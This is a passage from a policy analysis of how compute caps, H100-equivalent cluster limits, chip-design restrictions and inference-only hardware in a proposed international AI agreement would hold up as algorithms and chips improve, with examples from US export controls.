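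MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that better algorithms and better hardware both make it easier to train a dangerous AI. The full draft adds that a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity, which makes it easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts. Chips ten times as efficient would do the same work on 0.7 megawatts, which is what 1,000 H100s draw.

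The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and industrial automation, if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. A chip-layout program is a specific application, but the exemption probably wouldn't help engineers who use it on an AI chip, because Article VIII restricts the result. They could still use the same program on a phone processor. The draft's definition of AI chips may also include hardware designed for other purposes that can be repurposed for AI, as graphics processors were.

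Under the draft, a technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which researchers may do under monitoring, and "banned" work. The draft doesn't assign chip design to either category. If the body banned chip design, member states would also have to stop companies from supplying controlled tools for it, including companies that only sell the software.

Enforcement would be harder for chip design than for AI research if inspectors had to follow individuals. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, while the main hardware companies employ around a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial. They suggest monitoring the manufacturers instead. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and a secret design provides no compute until a factory makes the chips. Barnett and colleagues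 mention inspections to ensure that factories make only authorised designs, but judge that these would need significant work before they were practical.

Better chip designs could weaken this control. If they made up for older manufacturing in practice, as they did in the *Defying Moore* simulations, inspectors would have to watch more than the few factories that make today's best chips. The draft partly covers this, since its definition of advanced chips goes back to the 28-nanometre process. However, China may have less incentive to stay in any such agreement as it becomes able to make its own competitive chips, and a good design tool could help it do so sooner.

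Barnett and colleagues also consider a simpler measure, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rival states could check from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had shut down. No improved design could then reach a data centre, whether it came from a person, a narrow tool or a general model. They think such a halt, if it came soon enough, might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or algorithms. But nobody would get new chips for harmless uses either.

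### What a cap on training stops

A cap on training limits the total number of operations that go into a model. The MIRI draft would require inspectors to approve and monitor any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and would ban runs above 10^24. It would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training of models that existed before the agreement began, because people have downloaded many of them and nobody could collect all the copies.

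These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Aguirre, writing when leading models took 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, suggests a much looser ban at 10^27 FLOP. He would also cap the speed at which a developer runs a model at 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed by the draft's measure.

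Current law sets thresholds for training compute but does not cap it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. Under both laws, developers above the threshold have duties such as reporting serious incidents. A developer with better chips can train a larger model under either law if it meets those duties.

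A cap in FLOP, such as 10^24, allows the same number of operations however fast the chips are. If a lab is already at the cap and its chips become 10 per cent faster, it can finish the run in about 9 per cent less time or with about 9 per cent fewer chips, but it can't do more training on the model. The cap therefore blocks one use of the extra compute in premise 4, whether the gain is 10 per cent or tenfold.

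The lab can still use the compute to run more copies of the models it has, or to train several models that each stay under the cap. The MIRI draft permits people to keep running existing models, so most of a design gain would probably go to running them. Aguirre's second cap would limit this too, at least for any one model. He also discusses chips that need regular permission to keep working, so that authorities could stop a model by withholding permission.

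A weaker approach would redirect compute without capping it. IFP, an American think tank, proposed in 2026 that if automated AI research becomes too risky, policymakers should give companies incentives to move compute into inference, new applications or safety work. A better chip would then lead mostly to wider use of AI. But a developer can also use inference for AI research, by running a model that writes code and plans experiments, so officials would have to check how developers were using their models.

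None of these caps would affect the training of a narrow design tool. Training AlphaFold took less than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring in the MIRI draft. If a layout program needs a similar amount, a company could train it without telling anyone. The caps would restrict only what developers did with the resulting chips.

### Why inspectors should count performance

A cap works only if inspectors can find the chips that could be used to exceed it. The MIRI draft therefore requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The limit is meant to leave hobbyists unaffected while making it impractically slow to reach 10^24 FLOP in secret.

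Suppose each of 16 H100s does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40 per cent of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers. Together they do 6.4 × 10^15, so they need

10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and 50 per cent of the rated speed. On those assumptions it takes two years. The table shows how much both figures fall if the chips are ten times as fast but the owner may still have sixteen of them.

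| Sixteen unmonitored chips | Useful FLOP/s per chip | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 4 × 10^14 | 18 days | 5 years |
| H100, 8-bit numbers | 10^15 | 7 days | 2 years |
| Ten times as fast, 16-bit numbers | 4 × 10^15 | 2 days | 6 months |
| Ten times as fast, 8-bit numbers | 10^16 | 18 hours | 10 weeks |

A limit of sixteen chips would get weaker as designs improved, so the draft counts "H100-equivalents" instead. A chip's score is its speed times the length of the numbers it works with, divided by the same product for an H100. Including the length stops a chip from scoring higher just by using shorter numbers. Only one chip with ten times an H100's score could stay outside a monitored facility. At 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, it would need about eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

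Google's TPU 8t does 12.6 × 10^15 operations a second with 4-bit numbers, so it counts as about 3.2 H100s. Five TPU 8ts would fall just under the limit, and a sixth would bring the group under monitoring.

Production quotas need the same care. The MIRI draft would let the coalition's leaders limit how many AI chips factories make each year, to prevent a country from building up a large stock and then leaving the agreement. If the quota counted chips, a design tool that made each chip 10 per cent faster would let countries acquire 10 per cent more compute. If it counted H100-equivalents, the tool would only reduce the number of chips they were allowed.

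Even if compute is counted by performance, falling prices could let many more people legally own a cluster at the limit. Chip performance per dollar has been rising 49 per cent a year, and at that rate the 500,000-dollar cluster would cost about 68,000 dollars after five years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that developers might eventually train a dangerous model across many small clusters, each of which is legal. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links or work together on a job, and it restricts research on spreading training across many sites. But inspectors would have more clusters to track, and cheaper chips would make that worse.

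Today's design tools add little to this problem. Even if inspectors ignored performance entirely, chips that were 10 per cent faster would shorten the five years to about four and a half.

### How algorithms erode the cap

As algorithms get more out of each operation, a compute cap that is safe today may later allow dangerous models, even if nobody breaks the rules and chips stop improving.

*Taking control* (2023) proposed a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues chose the same number two years later. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could produce the capability that needed about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, so the later cap was about nine times looser in practice.

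Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a given model by 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train now will take 10^24 in about two years at the low end, and in about seven months at the high end. At their recent pace, chips would need almost six years to deliver ten times the performance per dollar. A one-time chip-design gain of 10 per cent helps someone evading a compute cap about as much as one month of algorithmic progress at the slowest rate.

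Regulators can lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, but they must also lower the size of cluster they monitor. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that size has to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one within about two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to monitor gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict research on algorithms.

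They also worry about sudden improvements. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The draft would let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, while the leading countries decided whether to keep the change. But a government can't make people forget a published method, and Barnett lists continued algorithmic progress among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse.

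A low cap may erode more slowly than the threefold rate suggests. Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the recent progress to methods whose advantage grows with compute, so those methods would help less below 10^24 FLOP than in the largest models. A strict cap would also make it harder to discover more of them, since researchers could not test their ideas at scale.

Longer reasoning is another problem, because it improves a model's answers without more training, and better chips make it cheaper. Barnett thinks longer reasoning might require monitoring inference too, though if dangerous amounts of reasoning need a large cluster, that cluster would already be under inspection.

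### Chips that can do less

Regulators could also try to make chips less fungible. Barnett and colleagues describe inference-only hardware, meaning chips whose architecture prevents efficient training, and think it would take significant effort to put into practice. Companies already design chips mainly for inference to save money and power. But a chip that is poor value for training might still be able to do it, so a regulator would need much stronger assurance than a customer does.

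Limits on the links between chips could achieve something similar with ordinary hardware. Training on many chips requires them to exchange far more data than inference does, at least with the algorithms of 2025. If a data centre connects its chips only through slow cables, its owner can run models there but can't practically train large ones. The MIRI draft would let inspectors restrict links for this reason, and would also let them restrict a chip's speed, memory speed or numerical precision. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to data-centre controls, including limits on links, but think controls built into chips still lack working prototypes.

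American export rules provide a partial test of such limits. In 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that combined high speed with fast links. Nvidia responded by making a version of the H100 that it could legally sell there, the H800, with less than half the link speed. Even with the slower links, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, using three times as much compute as the MIRI draft would allow. In 2023 the government dropped link speed as a criterion and used measures of processing performance instead, which put the H800 on the restricted list.

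Nvidia then offered China the H20, which has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. This made it weak for training but good for inference. The US government restricted it too in April 2025, and has changed its policy since. Counting H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed can greatly underestimate how many copies of a model H20s can run, because memory often limits how fast a model produces text.

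Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining failed more clearly. In 2021 gamers could not get graphics cards because miners were buying them, so Nvidia released cards that detected a common type of mining and ran it at about half speed. By May 2022 miners had recovered the full speed. The H800's slower links were built into the hardware, whereas the mining limit relied on detecting work that the chip could still do at full speed. A regulator would therefore do better to remove a capability than to try to detect its use.

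However, restricted chips and chips that inspectors could monitor remotely both require new designs. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features to take two to five years to develop. A complete ban on chip design would hinder this work, and a narrow design tool could speed it up. The coalition would have to permit some chip design while ensuring that the new chips weren't also much faster.

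### Displacement when the restriction holds

Even a chip that can only run inference may increase the amount of training, because it frees flexible chips that were doing inference. Nvidia tried a similar approach in 2021, when it began selling processors that could only be used for cryptocurrency mining, hoping that miners would buy them and leave its graphics cards to gamers.

The lab from the earlier example has 100 units of general chips and uses 60 for inference and 40 for training. If a new law let it buy only inference-only chips, it could buy 60 units of those, move its inference to them, and use all 100 general units for training, two and a half times as many as before. At first, then, the law would not reduce training, and the lab could expand it as fast as the new chips arrived.

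But the lab can no longer replace its general chips. Suppose it loses a fifth of the remaining ones each year as they fail or become too expensive to run. It has 41 units left after four years and 33 after five, so its training compute drops below the original 40 shortly after the fourth year. If the inference-only chips can also do 30 per cent of the training work, by generating attempts for reinforcement learning, the drop below 40 comes after almost six years. In this example, displacement delays the effect of the law by several years but can't prevent it.

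But if the lab can keep buying some flexible chips, each new inference-only chip may free another flexible one, and the lab may never run short. The same is true of a country that can import only restricted chips but makes flexible ones at home. Scher and colleagues insist on locating existing chips as well as tracking new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

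A cap on the compute used in each training run avoids the problem. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP and inspectors monitor every large cluster, a lab that frees 60 units of general chips still can't use them for a larger run. Restricted chips would then mainly make inspection easier, since a site with only those chips would need less scrutiny.

Restricting chips to inference also doesn't stop people from running a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a few GPUs can run it. If such a model can do AI research, its owner can run the model on inference-only chips to search for better algorithms. Authorities would then have to monitor even small clusters, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Better chips would let the owner run more copies of the model, and the cap on training would not limit how many.
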